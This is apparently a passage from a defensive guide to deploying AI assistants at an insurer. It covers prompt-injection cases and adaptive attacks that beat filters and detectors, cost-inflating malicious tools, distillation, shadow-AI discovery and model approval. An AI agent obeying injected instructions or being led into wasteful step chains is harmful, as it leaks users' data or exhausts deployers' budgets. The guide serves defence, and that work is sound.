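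A flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's consumer assistant, let attackers access a signed-in user's data if the user clicked a crafted link. According to Hexnode, a device-management company, the flaw gave Copilot no new permissions, so attackers could access only what that user's Copilot already could. This included email and calendar data from connected services.

### Controls that don't depend on the model's judgement

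Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. For the claims assistant, the application should look up the logged-in customer and fetch that customer's claims, rather than give the model a search tool for the whole database and tell it not to reveal other customers' claims. The refund tool can reject any amount above a set limit and pay only into the account already on file. An attacker who manipulates the model still can't change these rules, because ordinary software enforces them.

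*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested this approach using Progent, software that checks every action the model requests against a policy. Without Progent, injections succeeded in 58% of tests in a Slack-style messaging application, 19% in a banking one and none in an office workspace. With it, the average across the three was 4.2%. Tailoring the attack to Progent did not raise the average, which was 2.6%. The researchers used only one hand-written attack template and a fairly weak model, so a persistent attacker might do better. The result is still encouraging, because tailored attacks have raised success rates from near zero to over 90% against defences that work inside the model.

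To write a tool policy, somebody has to decide what each task needs, and a rule that is too strict stops legitimate work. Tool policies also can't catch an attack that stays within the rules. For example, a policy that checks only whether an email's recipient is a customer will let the assistant send one customer's details to another.

A deployer can also keep untrusted content away from the model that has the tools. For example, a model with no tools reads an invoice and returns only the amount, the date and the invoice number. Ordinary software checks that the amount is a number and the date is a date, then passes all three fields to the model that has the tools. The amount can still be false, but it can't contain instructions. This method works well for forms and invoices, but badly for an assistant that must read a long complaint and respond to everything in it, because the free text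 has to reach the model.

A weaker version puts everything in one prompt and warns the model not to follow instructions in the document. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested such a warning on a very small open model. The model followed the injected instruction in 20 of 144 trials without the warning and in 18 of 144 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A warning might work better on a larger model, but a deployer shouldn't rely on one as a control without testing it on the model it uses.

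Human approval suits actions that are high-stakes or hard to undo, such as large payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. The approver should see the recipient, amount and attachment taken from the action, not from the model's description of it. If an assistant requests approval for everything, users will soon approve requests without checking them. Suppose the insurer's assistant takes 2,000 actions a day. If every action needs approval, a handler who spends 30 seconds on each needs nearly 17 hours. If only refunds above $500 and emails to new addresses need approval, there might be 40 requests, which take 20 minutes.

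Approval has to come before the action, because people often won't notice anything wrong afterwards. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests of AI agents that browse the web, 194 injected attacks made an agent change something, such as a record or a setting. In 182 of them, the agent also finished the user's task.

### What filters catch

An input filter examines text before the model reads it and blocks what looks like an injection. An output filter examines the model's answer or proposed action before it takes effect. Filters are popular because a deployer can add one without redesigning the application. Their published scores can be very misleading, though, because many tests use a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers change the ones that fail.

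*BrowseSafe++* shows that a detector can block most injected web pages and still rarely stop an attacker who adapts. The paper tested a detector in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, and replaced every page the detector flagged with a notice. The detector blocked 94.53% of the original injected pages. But when an attacker could adapt over as many as 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded in 84.18% of the tasks, compared with 93.55% without the detector. The detector did slow the attacker down, which gives a deployer more chance to notice.

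Filters also vary greatly. *CounterSteer* (2026) compared several defences on a standard set of agent tasks, using an attacker that improved its text over six rounds. The table gives the attacks' average success rate against three open models.

| Defence | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 73% | 38% |
| PromptGuard-2 filter | 53% | 67% | 37% |
| PIGuard filter | 17% | 36% | no figure |

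In *CounterSteer*'s tests, the injection filter PIGuard stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, while another filter, PromptGuard-2, stopped only about a fifth. An auditor therefore learns very little from knowing only that a deployer has an injection filter. PIGuard did less well on Qwen3-30B, so a deployer that changes its model should test its filter again. *CounterSteer* proposes a competing defence, which would give its researchers a reason to make filters look bad, but PIGuard slightly outperformed that defence on gpt-oss-20b.

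*Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that two detectors in production use made up for mediocre overall scores by catching the most dangerous attacks. They missed between 53% and 68% of the attacks that worked on two small models, and the attacks they missed succeeded about as often as those they caught.

The results are better for jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its safety rules and produce harmful content. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested each defence with 300 attempts. Attackers succeeded about 74% of the time against an unprotected model, and five of six simpler safeguards made no clear difference. A guard model, which is a separate model that screens for harmful content, cut the rate to 3%. A request for malware is probably easier to recognise than an injected instruction, which may look like any other sentence in a business email. An insurer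 worried about what its chatbot might write for strangers therefore has good reason to buy a guard model, though one is likely to be less effective at finding instructions hidden in invoices.

Choosing a stronger model reduces the risk but does not remove it. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that the most robust model it tested resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest number of queries tested. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a test built around office work such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in such findings, but this one is consistent with the paper's.

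Simple output filters may be more worthwhile than their reputation suggests. Software can strip images and outside links from every answer, or block any message that contains more than one customer's account number, without judging anyone's intentions. These rules have gaps, as EchoLeak showed, and they annoy people who want links. Input filters have drawbacks too. At a hypothetical false-alarm rate of 1%, an insurer that processes 20,000 documents a day would wrongly block 200 of them, and someone would have to review them.

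### Using the product for something else

One customer who uses the claims assistant for homework costs the insurer almost nothing. The cost grows when somebody connects the assistant to a program and shares access. If tokens hypothetically cost $3 per million, a claims question that uses 3,000 tokens costs about one cent, while a programming task that uses 500,000 costs $1.50. A thousand strangers who each run four such programming tasks a day would cost the insurer $6,000 daily.

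People do share access in this way. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* reposts a diary entry from the SANS Internet Storm Center, a security monitoring group, about a decoy that imitated a model service. Somebody added the decoy to a collection of "free" models and passed it on to others. A real programmer then used it without knowing who was running it, and the decoy received the conversation so far, the contents of files and a list of the tools on the programmer's computer.

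Other users want help with crimes. In October 2026, the security company Sekoia published results from a decoy server it had set up running Flowise, a tool for connecting language models to databases, credentials and other software. One attacker stole the server's credentials, then tried to get its AI agent to help with further attacks by giving it real information gathered about possible targets to analyse. A customer using an ordinary chat window could make the same kind of request without breaking in, and either person could get a real company's account suspended. One attacker on one decoy can't show how common this is, but the case shows that an intruder may value a company's AI agent as well as its data.

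The best protection is to make the product less general. If customers mostly ask about the status of a claim, the application can offer that as a button and use a model only for other questions. It can limit the length of questions and answers, which hardly affects someone asking about a burst pipe but makes the assistant nearly useless for programming. A small classifier can reject questions unrelated to insurance. It will sometimes reject a real customer's question, so the insurer should offer another way to get help. Standing instructions to discuss only insurance are worth including because they are easy to add, but users can often get around them.

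### Exhausting the budget or the capacity

An attacker can also make each request far more expensive than usual. Agents are especially vulnerable, because an agent works in steps and normally sends the model the whole history again at each one. If every step adds *a* tokens, a task with *n* steps uses

*a* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *a* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

input tokens in total. With 1,000 tokens a step, five steps use 15,000 tokens and fifty steps use 1,275,000. The task is ten times as long and uses 85 times as many tokens. Many providers charge less for repeated text, which reduces the bill but doesn't remove the problem.

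Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, demonstrated this with a malicious tool that drew agents into long chains of unnecessary steps. The agents still finished their tasks, so users had little reason to complain. Across six models, the cost of a query rose by up to 658 times. Other experiments found smaller increases. *SkillBloat* (2026) describes attacks that tampered with skills, the add-on instructions that programmers give to coding agents. The best attacks raised token use by an average of 5 to 10 times, and the cost of one very simple task rose from $0.21 to $5.41. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) reviews an experiment in a realistic deployment that found a rise of six or seven times. For planning, ten times the normal cost seems a more sensible assumption than 658 times.

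Many agents have flaws that let an attacker make them do extra work, although how much extra is uncertain. *Persistent Billable State* cites a study that found 36 such flaws in 16 of 20 open-source agents. An attacker doesn't always need a malicious tool, because a document can also trigger the extra work.

The spending cap on the insurer's key limits the total loss, but a single abuser who reaches the cap shuts out every other customer. Per-user limits prevent this. They should count tokens or money as well as requests, because one request can cost as much as hundreds of normal ones. For example, if the insurer's heaviest legitimate users cost 20 cents a day, it could allow each policyholder $1. An abuser would then need 5,000 policyholder accounts to reach a daily cap of $5,000, and few attackers could get that many. If the assistant doesn't require a login, the insurer can limit use only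 by internet address or browser, and an attacker can change both easily.

Capacity needs a separate limit because providers restrict how many tokens an account can use each minute, so a few users running many long tasks at once can crowd out everyone else without spending much. The application can allow each user one or two tasks at a time and stop any task after, say, 15 steps. *SkillBloat* found that capping the length of the model's output reduced the extra cost but sometimes prevented the agent from finishing. A deployer should therefore check how many steps and tokens its real tasks need before setting these limits, and let staff with unusual work ask for more.

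### Copying a model through its answers

In distillation, someone sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) calls this an attack when that person can only query the original model and wants to copy its capabilities. *DistillGuard* (2026) describes copying a model's capabilities with a few thousand queries that cost tens of dollars.

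The provider loses most from this, but it can happen through a deployer's product. If a rival questions the insurer's assistant, the insurer pays for the inference, and to the provider it looks as if the insurer's account is collecting the answers. The deployer may also lose the value of its own work. A law firm that has spent a year refining an assistant's instructions and reference documents could find that a competitor has trained a model to give much the same answers.

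The deployer's own staff can also misuse a model. An engineer might try to save money by training a small in-house model on an expensive model's answers, without knowing that providers restrict this practice, called distillation. OpenAI's terms, for example, prohibit it, according to *DistillGuard*. The company may lose its account even if the engineer used an approved model through an approved account.

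Per-user limits help only against careless attempts to copy a model. Someone who spreads 5,000 questions over 100 accounts and ten days asks five questions per account per day, as an ordinary customer might. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) treats hundreds of accounts, each behaving like a normal user, as the realistic threat. Looking at many accounts together is more promising. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) compares each batch of incoming traffic with past normal traffic, so it works without identifying which accounts belong together. But according to *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the methods now in use probably detect most campaigns only in hindsight.

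Query monitoring also produces false accusations. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) found that a monitor flagged people who were legitimately evaluating a model as readily as those who were copying it, and that slowing down a suspicious group of accounts hurt the honest users in it. It recommends that a person review each case before anyone restricts an account. For most deployers, whose products answer questions about claims or deliveries, a login and a sensible daily query limit are probably enough. A company whose product is the answers has more reason to pay for monitoring and for people to review what it flags.

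## Finding out which models are already in use

An organisation needs to know which AI tools its staff already use before it decides which to approve. Suppose an insurer approves two writing assistants and blocks everything else, unaware that its fraud team depends on another tool to read handwritten invoices. The team will stop checking those invoices or move the work to personal phones, where the insurer can't detect it. NCSC New Zealand, the country's cyber security agency, therefore advises organisations to identify shadow IT (any technology that staff use without approval) before acting on it. Its British counterpart, the NCSC, describes asset records as the foundation for most other areas of security.

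An organisation can't wait for a complete inventory before approving models, because it will never have one. If the insurer learns that a tool is leaking customer records, it should block the tool that day. But a few weeks of searching should improve the first catalogue considerably.

The search may find many unapproved tools. *Shadow AI is already inside your company* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that four in five AI tools observed by the security company Reco operated without IT oversight, and that small companies averaged 414 unapproved tools per 1,000 employees. Reco sells software that finds such tools, so these figures are weak evidence of how common the tools are elsewhere.

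As well as listing tools, the insurer should record who uses which model, through which route, with what data and for what purpose. Software inventories often don't count each use separately. Microsoft counts each combination of user, device and type of agent, so Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears once even if an employee runs it in 15 project folders on one device. That entry wouldn't show whether one of the folders contains customer records.

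### Invoices and cloud records

Supplier invoices, card statements and expense claims show which AI subscriptions the company pays for and who bought them. In *Shadow AI*, Sreedharan (2026) recommends starting with records like these because they require no new software. These records miss free accounts, subscriptions that staff pay for themselves, and AI features included in the price of other software.

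An aggregator's invoice shows how much a team spent but may not show which models it used. The insurer should ask the account's owner for a usage report, which usually lists the models.

Cloud service records can show which of the company's accounts called a model, which model it was and when. Microsoft offers an inventory of agents built on Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and its own platforms, once the customer has switched on the necessary features. These records cover only the accounts the company has connected, so they miss a developer who opens a separate account or calls a provider with a personal API key.

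Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues (2026), in *AI Trust OS*, propose finding AI applications missing from an organisation's inventory by searching the records that engineers already collect for debugging. Services such as LangSmith and Datadog can record each model call and the application that made it, so software could check those records against the inventory. The framework is conceptual, and it would miss a prototype that nobody had connected to a monitoring service.

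### Network logs and sign-ins

Before a laptop connects to a website, it normally looks up the site's numerical address on a DNS server. DNS logs therefore show which AI services staff contact, and a firewall or web proxy may also record the user and the amount of data sent. Security software compares these records with a list of known services. Microsoft's *Find your cloud app and calculate risk scores* describes a list of over 31,000 entries, with categories for model providers and MCP servers. MCP servers connect agents to tools and data through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. By default, the software can't discover a service that isn't on the list, but an administrator can add it.

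*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes several other gaps in network records. The records don't show which program opened a connection, so an approved application and an employee's own script look the same if both call OpenAI. Laptops often leave the office network, and newer encryption can hide the name of the site. If an agent uses an aggregator such as OpenRouter, the log shows only the aggregator, not the model used. A relay, which offers a provider's service under a different web address, may look like an ordinary website.

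Researchers can identify models from the size and timing of encrypted traffic, with 97.7% balanced accuracy in one benchmark that Canale and Soulis cite. But the method requires equipment on the network path and doesn't identify the user or program. Similar methods can also infer what people are discussing, information that an inventory doesn't need.

Single sign-on lets staff use their work login for other companies' services, and the identity system records who signed in to what. It also records consent grants, in which an employee allows an outside application to access work data, for example by letting a meeting-notes tool read their calendar and email. If the insurer is mainly worried about customer data, consent grants are probably the best place to start, because they show the person, the tool and the data it can access. A grant may also remain valid long after the employee stops using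 the tool. Sign-in records miss anyone who registers with a personal email address or a separate password, and any program that uses an API key.

### Code, packages and laptops

Scanning source code for AI libraries, model names and provider addresses can reveal applications that nobody registered. It doesn't show whether the code is in use, and it can identify the wrong provider if the program reads the address from a setting at startup. It also misses scripts that staff keep on their laptops.

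Package scans look for models inside stored software. JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* describes one that sorts models into managed, unmanaged and partially managed. A model is partially managed if the company has made a decision about it in some projects but not others. The scan covers only model packages in repositories that an administrator has selected, so an empty result may mean only that the models are in other repositories.

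Endpoint scans examine the laptops themselves. Microsoft's scan can find more than 20 named agents on Windows and macOS, and it shows settings such as auto-approval, which lets an agent act without asking its user. Microsoft (2026) also describes blocking common ways of running one of these agents, OpenClaw. The list of named agents won't include one that an employee has just written.

Endpoint scans are especially useful for finding models that staff run locally. An employee can download an open model and run it on a laptop with free software such as Ollama. Running the model creates no provider invoice and no outside traffic. A network log may show the download, and an endpoint scan can find the software, the model files or the local port that other programs use to call the model. Prompts sent to a local model can stay on the laptop, which is an advantage, but the company has no record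 of them and perhaps nobody has checked where the model came from.

### A detector for agents that are not on a list

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program that looks for both known and home-made agents on Windows laptops. They divide what it looks for into nine classes.

| Class | Examples | Usual route to a model |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line coding agents | Claude Code, Codex CLI | Provider, aggregator or an address the user sets |
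| Desktop agents | Claude Desktop | Provider |
| AI code editors | Cursor, Windsurf | The editor company's servers |
| Assistants added to other code editors | GitHub Copilot, Cline | The assistant company's servers or an address the user sets |
| Software for running models locally | Ollama, LM Studio | The same laptop |
| AI browsers and browser extensions | Perplexity Comet | The browser or extension company's servers |
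| Frameworks for building agents | CrewAI, AutoGen | Any |
| Home-made agents | A script that calls a model in a loop and runs commands | Any, often an aggregator or relay |
| Supporting infrastructure | MCP servers, automated browsers | None of its own, since it serves other agents |

Home-made agents are the hardest to find because they have no installer or product name. On the test laptop, the traces of Claude Code were its program name, running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration files and usage history. The only traces of a home-made Python agent were a network connection and a shell, a program that runs typed commands.

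An organisation can't identify model use just by looking for programs that connect to the internet and run commands, because ordinary developer tools do both. Canale and Soulis use the term "behavioural twins" for two programs that behave identically but contact different services, such as an agent that calls a model and a script that checks for software updates. A detector that relies only on behaviour can't distinguish them, so it either misses the agent or flags the harmless script.

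Agent Detector checks which services a program contacts. Its catalogue contains 39 signatures that identify known products and 184 addresses of AI services, including 25 for aggregators and seven for known relays. If a program connects to one of these services and has started a shell, Agent Detector reports it as a probable agent. It also looks for local models, MCP servers and settings that redirect a program to an unfamiliar address.

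The researchers tested Agent Detector on 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not complete agents, and nine benign workloads. Three of the benign workloads closely matched the agents' behaviour, and most of the others were routine programming tasks. The synthetic agents contacted real services with invalid keys, which produced realistic connections without sending any data. The researchers ran the whole set five times and compared Agent Detector with a search for known program names and with two behavioural rules. The table counts what each method flagged in most of the five runs.

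| Method | Agents flagged (of 12) | Components flagged (of 3) | Benign workloads flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known program names | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behavioural rule for script-running programs | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Behavioural rule for any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins, along with a routine command to install software packages. The search for program names could not find the synthetic agents, because they had no product names, but it did find real AI tools on the laptop.

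Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how well it performs, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. It caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs. The researchers had also corrected it after earlier versions flagged a benign workload and missed several agents in the same test. When they repeated the five runs with administrator rights, it found 11 of the 12 agents. It raised no false alarms on the nine benign workloads, but even if these were a random sample of office software, which they aren't, that result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 34% (at the 95% confidence level).

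The researchers ran the whole test on one developer's laptop with a consumer edition of Windows. A data-science team may run harmless programs that resemble agents in ways the test didn't cover. The researchers say the test shows where each kind of evidence fails, but can't be used to rank detectors or estimate how they would perform across a company. They propose a trial on employees' laptops as the next step.

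Several of Agent Detector's reported blind spots are caused by timing. Many providers share internet addresses with unrelated websites, so Agent Detector can recognise a connection to them only while the domain name is still in the laptop's cache, where it stays for one to five minutes after being looked up. An hourly scan will usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open to such a provider. Anthropic publishes addresses reserved for its own service, so connections to it remain recognisable.

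Agent Detector also missed an agent that ran for only five seconds. It found another agent, which connected intermittently, in 15 of 40 scans run at random times. If each hourly scan independently had that same chance of finding the intermittent agent, there would be a 98% chance of finding it at least once in an eight-hour day. But if an employee ran the five-second agent once a day at a random time, hourly scans would catch it about once every 720 days. Continuously recording programs and connections would detect most of what the scans miss, but would cost more.

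Agent Detector would miss other agents however often it scanned. It missed one that used an unknown relay written into the agent's code, and another inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows. It can't find agents that run entirely in the cloud, and it is designed to skip web browsers, leaving them to network controls. An employee with administrator rights could switch it off. The catalogue also needs constant updates, because AI companies keep changing their products and addresses.

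Scanning also reduces employees' privacy, because hourly results gradually show when each of them works with an agent. Canale and Soulis therefore advise deciding in advance how long to keep the results and who may see them. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand and, if they have at least 50 employees, consult the works council.

### Asking staff and suppliers

Staff can explain what they use a tool for and what they would do without it, which logs rarely show. Sreedharan notes that a short, blame-free survey can also reveal mobile apps that appear in no log. The NCSC's *Shadow IT* (2023) warns that if an organisation punishes people for using unapproved tools, their colleagues will hide the ones they use. The insurer could promise not to discipline anyone for using a tool they declare by a certain date, except in cases of theft or fraud. Some people will still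 conceal what they use, as surveys of staff have found, and others will forget a tool or not realise that it contains AI.

AI features in software the company has already bought are easy to miss. Suppose the supplier of the insurer's claims software adds a button that summarises a claim by sending it to a model provider. If the price stays the same, the invoice doesn't change. Staff sign in as before, and their laptops still connect only to the supplier, whose servers call the model. Network logs, sign-in records and endpoint scans may therefore show nothing new.

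The insurer has to find these features by reading release notes, checking the software's administrator settings and asking the supplier. It should ask which model each feature uses, who hosts the model, what happens to the data and whether the insurer can switch the feature off. It should also ask for notice of changes because, as Fintech News Singapore points out, a supplier can replace a model in an automatic update that the customer never approved. An insurer with 300 suppliers could start with those that hold customer data.

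Regulators may expect this work. According to Fintech News Singapore, guidelines that the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed in 2025 would have financial institutions include embedded AI features and commercial products in a central inventory. In its response, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, objected to separate, duplicate processes for AI tools embedded in other services. That is a reasonable objection to a second supplier review, but the insurer can avoid one by adding a few questions to its existing review and recording the answers in its inventory.

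### Estimating what remains unseen

The overlap between two sources gives a rough estimate of how many tools both have missed. Suppose expense claims reveal 40 AI tools, an endpoint scan reveals 30, and 12 appear in both. The insurer has found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different tools. Expense claims revealed 12 of the 30 tools in the endpoint scan, or 40%. If they also revealed 40% of all the tools in use, the total is

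40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

and 100 − 58 = 42 tools remain unseen. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping.

The estimate assumes that the sources are independent, meaning that a tool's appearance in one doesn't change its chance of appearing in the other. But popular tools tend to appear in both sources and obscure ones in neither, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose the company has 50 popular tools and 200 obscure ones. Expense claims reveal 60% of the popular tools and the endpoint scan 40%, while each reveals 5% of the obscure ones. The sources would then find 40 and 30 tools, with about 12 in both, as before. But the true total would be 250, and 192 tools would remain unseen instead of the estimated 42.

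If the sources tend to reveal different kinds of tools, the estimate is too high. Suppose there are 100 tools, half of them paid and half free. Expense claims reveal 70% of the paid tools and, through occasional notes on a claim, 10% of the free ones. The endpoint scan reveals 10% of the paid tools and 50% of the free ones. The totals are again 40 and 30, but only six tools appear in both, so the estimate is 200. Missed matches also make the estimate too high. For example, somebody has to recognise that "OpenAI" on an invoice and "ChatGPT Desktop" in the scan refer to the same subscription.

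The estimate is also imprecise because an overlap of 12 is small. Even if the sources were independent, a rough 95% range for the total would be 65 to 130. The method also can't account for tools that neither source could find, such as a free chatbot on a personal phone. The insurer should use the estimate to decide whether to keep searching, but shouldn't report it as the number of tools in use. If a third source with different blind spots, such as a staff survey, reveals mostly new tools, many more probably remain undiscovered.

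### What to do with each find

The insurer can approve, replace, restrict or retire each use it finds. It should start with uses that involve customer data or let an agent take actions, and leave a tool that rewrites public marketing text until later. Each decision needs an owner and a deadline, or nobody will deal with the problems listed in the inventory.

Approval makes sense when the tool meets a real need and the insurer can accept its terms and risks. The fraud team's invoice reader might qualify once the insurer has a company contract with the supplier. If an approved tool can do the same work, the insurer should replace the unapproved one. It needs to test the replacement with the people who will use it, since they may have chosen the unapproved tool because the approved one was worse.

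The insurer can restrict a tool that is suitable for some work but not all of it. For example, it might allow a coding agent for developers who work with test data and forbid it on machines that hold claim records. This requires more supervision than allowing or forbidding the tool everywhere, so it is worth doing only when the tool is useful enough.

To retire a tool, the insurer has to tell people to stop using it, revoke consent grants, cancel API keys and subscriptions, move any work it needs to keep, and ask the supplier to delete the company's data. If a team depends on the tool, the insurer should give it time to move to something else, unless the risk is too serious to wait.

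Canale and Soulis argue that retiring tools becomes more important as agents start to create scripts and other agents that nobody approved. In their model, the number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if existing tools create new ones faster than the company retires old ones. If existing tools add 10% to the total each month and the company retires 5%, the total rises by 80% in a year, even if employees add nothing. If the company retires 15% a month, the total levels off. These rates are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of how quickly such tools create others. But a company that repeats its search every few months can measure how fast its number of unapproved tools is growing and see whether it is retiring them fast enough.

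## Deciding which models enter the approved catalogue

Once the insurer has found the models its staff already use, it has to decide which to permit and on what terms. Each entry in the approved catalogue should be specific enough for a newcomer to tell whether a particular use is allowed. The entry "Claude: approved" is too vague because it leaves open which version staff may use, whose computers run it, and whether a claims handler may paste in a medical report.

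### What the catalogue is meant to prevent

| Harm | How it could happen at the insurer | Fields that address it |
|---|---|---|
| Data goes to a host nobody has checked | A developer switches to a cheaper host of the same model | Provider, hosting route and region, retention terms, highest permitted data class |
| Somebody has tampered with the model file | An engineer downloads a well-known model from a stranger's account | Exact model and version, provider |
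| The model changes without notice | A general model name starts to point to a newer version over a weekend | Exact model and version, review date |
| The insurer breaks a licence or an export rule | A team puts a research-only model in a paid product, or opens a service to staff in a country the rules exclude | Permitted purposes, hosting route and region |
| Staff use a model beyond what anyone tested | A model tested on summaries starts recommending which claims to refuse | Permitted purposes, required safeguards |

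An entry also needs an owner, a review date and conditions for withdrawal, because an accurate entry may be wrong six months later.

Using a model beyond its tested purpose is probably the easiest of these harms to overlook, because the model itself is approved. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* (2024) describes the good practices that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, found when it reviewed selected banks in mid-2024. Most of the banks kept an inventory of their AI, and one of its main uses was to keep each model within its approved scope, including the purpose, jurisdiction and system for which the bank had tested it.

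A catalogue can't address every risk that people associate with it. *Approved-model registry and lifecycle*, from FINOS, a foundation that develops open-source software and standards for financial firms, lists ten threats related to such a catalogue. A catalogue can address some of these well, such as hosts with no limit on how long they keep data. It is less useful against poisoned training data, which FINOS notes may cause no visible symptoms until a major failure. For that threat, an entry can do little more than record that somebody considered it.

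### A completed entry

The model and companies in this example are fictional.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model and version | The full identifier that the application sends | heron-3-medium-2026-09-14 |
| Provider | The company that built the model and the company that hosts it | Built by Larkfield, hosted by Cloudmoor |
| Hosting route and region | Every company the request passes through, and where the model runs | Insurer's gateway to Cloudmoor in Frankfurt, with no aggregator and no overflow to other regions |
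| Permitted purposes | The tasks and the people, with likely misuses ruled out | Summarising complaints and claim letters for claims handlers. Not deciding claims or writing to customers |
| Highest permitted data class | The most sensitive data allowed | Confidential, including names and claim details. No bank details or medical reports, though a letter may mention an injury |
| Retention terms | What the host stores, for how long, who can read it and whether anyone trains on it | Prompts and answers deleted after 30 days. No training. Cloudmoor staff may read text flagged for abuse |
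| Required safeguards | Conditions without which the approval doesn't apply | Staff login. Access to the open claim only. Links and images removed from answers. No tools that send messages or pay money |
| Owner | A named person who answers for the use | Joan Pettifer, head of claims operations |
| Review date | A date, and events that bring it forward | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the version, host or terms change |
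| Conditions for withdrawal | Events that end or suspend the approval, and what staff do then | A breach at Cloudmoor, worse retention terms, or more than 1% of sampled summaries misstating the claim. Handlers then write summaries themselves |

The data class needs the most careful wording. A complaint about a burst pipe may mention that the customer slipped and broke a wrist. If the entry bans all health information, handlers will stop using the tool or ignore the rule, so the example bans medical reports but allows passing mentions of health. The owner should be a person rather than a team, because teams merge and change names, and then nobody acts when the review date arrives.

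### Pinning the version

Pinning a version means requesting one exact version instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. If the claims application requests only "heron-3-medium" and Larkfield updates the model on a Saturday, handlers will be using an untested model on Monday. The new version may be better on average but worse at this task, perhaps because it writes shorter summaries that omit the date of the damage.

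Providers eventually withdraw old versions, so an application pinned to one will stop working unless somebody tests a replacement in time. If the provider has announced a retirement date for the version, the review date should fall well before it.

Pinning also depends on the provider's honesty and care, because the insurer can't inspect the model behind the name. FINOS warns that providers may silently retrain a model, change its instructions or alter its default settings. The insurer can check for this by running the same 200 test questions every week. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so the insurer should compare the number of passes, not individual answers. If the number falls from 192 to 176, something has probably changed, but a fall to 188 could easily be chance.

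### One model, two hosts, two entries

Suppose another cloud platform, Ostrand (also fictional), offers the same version of Heron at a lower price. The insurer would have a different contract with Ostrand, which might store prompts for longer, process them in another country or let more of its staff read them. The insurer would not have checked any of this when it approved Heron based on Cloudmoor's terms.

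The answers may differ too, because some hosts run a model at lower numerical precision to save money, cut off long inputs or add their own filters. Suppose the insurer tests both hosts on 500 claim letters, and 485 of Cloudmoor's summaries contain every fact the handler needs, compared with 470 of Ostrand's. If those rates held for 2,000 summaries a day, switching to Ostrand would add 60 incomplete ones.

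Separate entries also help in an emergency. If Ostrand suffers a breach, the insurer can suspend Ostrand's entry and keep using Cloudmoor. The second entry takes less work than the first, because the insurer can reuse what it learned about who built the model and how it is licensed.

This is harder when an aggregator chooses the host. The insurer should either fix the host in the aggregator's settings or assess every host the aggregator might use, as well as the aggregator itself. The data class must then be one that the least trusted company on the route may receive. If Cloudmoor may receive confidential data but Ostrand only public text, an aggregator that can choose between them may receive only public text.

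### The assessment, step by step

The insurer should check, in order, the model's provenance, the contract, the host's security, the model's performance on the intended task and the remaining risk. This order protects data, because realistic tests could otherwise send claim letters to a company with which the insurer has no contract. It also saves work. Suppose staff propose 20 models, reading the documents takes half a day per model and rules out eight, and testing takes five days per model. Reading first takes 70 working days in total, 10 for reading and 60 for testing the remaining 12 models, whereas testing all 20 first takes 100 days, not counting the reading.

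Provenance covers who built the model, whether they based it on another model, and what the licence allows. The University of Oxford's internal checklist, *Use Open-Source AI models safely*, advises searching incident databases for the whole model family and its provider, as well as the exact version. For a hosted model, the insurer should also confirm that the seller has the right to offer it, since some discounted access is provided through stolen accounts.

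In the contract check, the insurer first identifies which contract applies, because a provider's consumer and business terms may treat the same text differently. It then needs to know what the host stores, where and for how long, whether anyone trains on it, and which other companies receive it. It should also look for exceptions, since a promise of zero data retention may not cover saved conversations or uploaded files, and a host may keep text that its abuse filters flag. The contract should require notice before any of this changes. This check establishes what the host has promised, and an auditor can later test whether the host complies.

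A contract can make the host pay for a failure, but it doesn't necessarily move responsibility to the host. According to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026), Singapore's regulator will hold financial institutions accountable for the AI in their services even when another company developed or operates it.

To check the host's security, the insurer can ask for an independent audit report and confirm that it covers the AI service, not just the company's older products. It should find out how the host separates customers' data and which employees can read prompts. It should also ask whether the host offers address restrictions and a hard spending cap, which limit the damage from a stolen key.

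The tests should use the task in the entry, with examples that resemble real work. University of Oxford advises using a defined set of tests, including attempts at prompt injection and other misuse, and saving every prompt and result. The number of tests matters. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives roughly

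*n* = 3 ÷ *p*

The insurer therefore needs about 300 tests without a misstated claim to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. A hundred such tests would still be consistent with a rate of 3%, or 60 misstated claims a day at 2,000 summaries. The calculation also assumes that the test letters resemble the ones handlers will receive, which is often the weaker assumption. Experienced handlers make mistakes too, so giving them the same letters provides a useful comparison.

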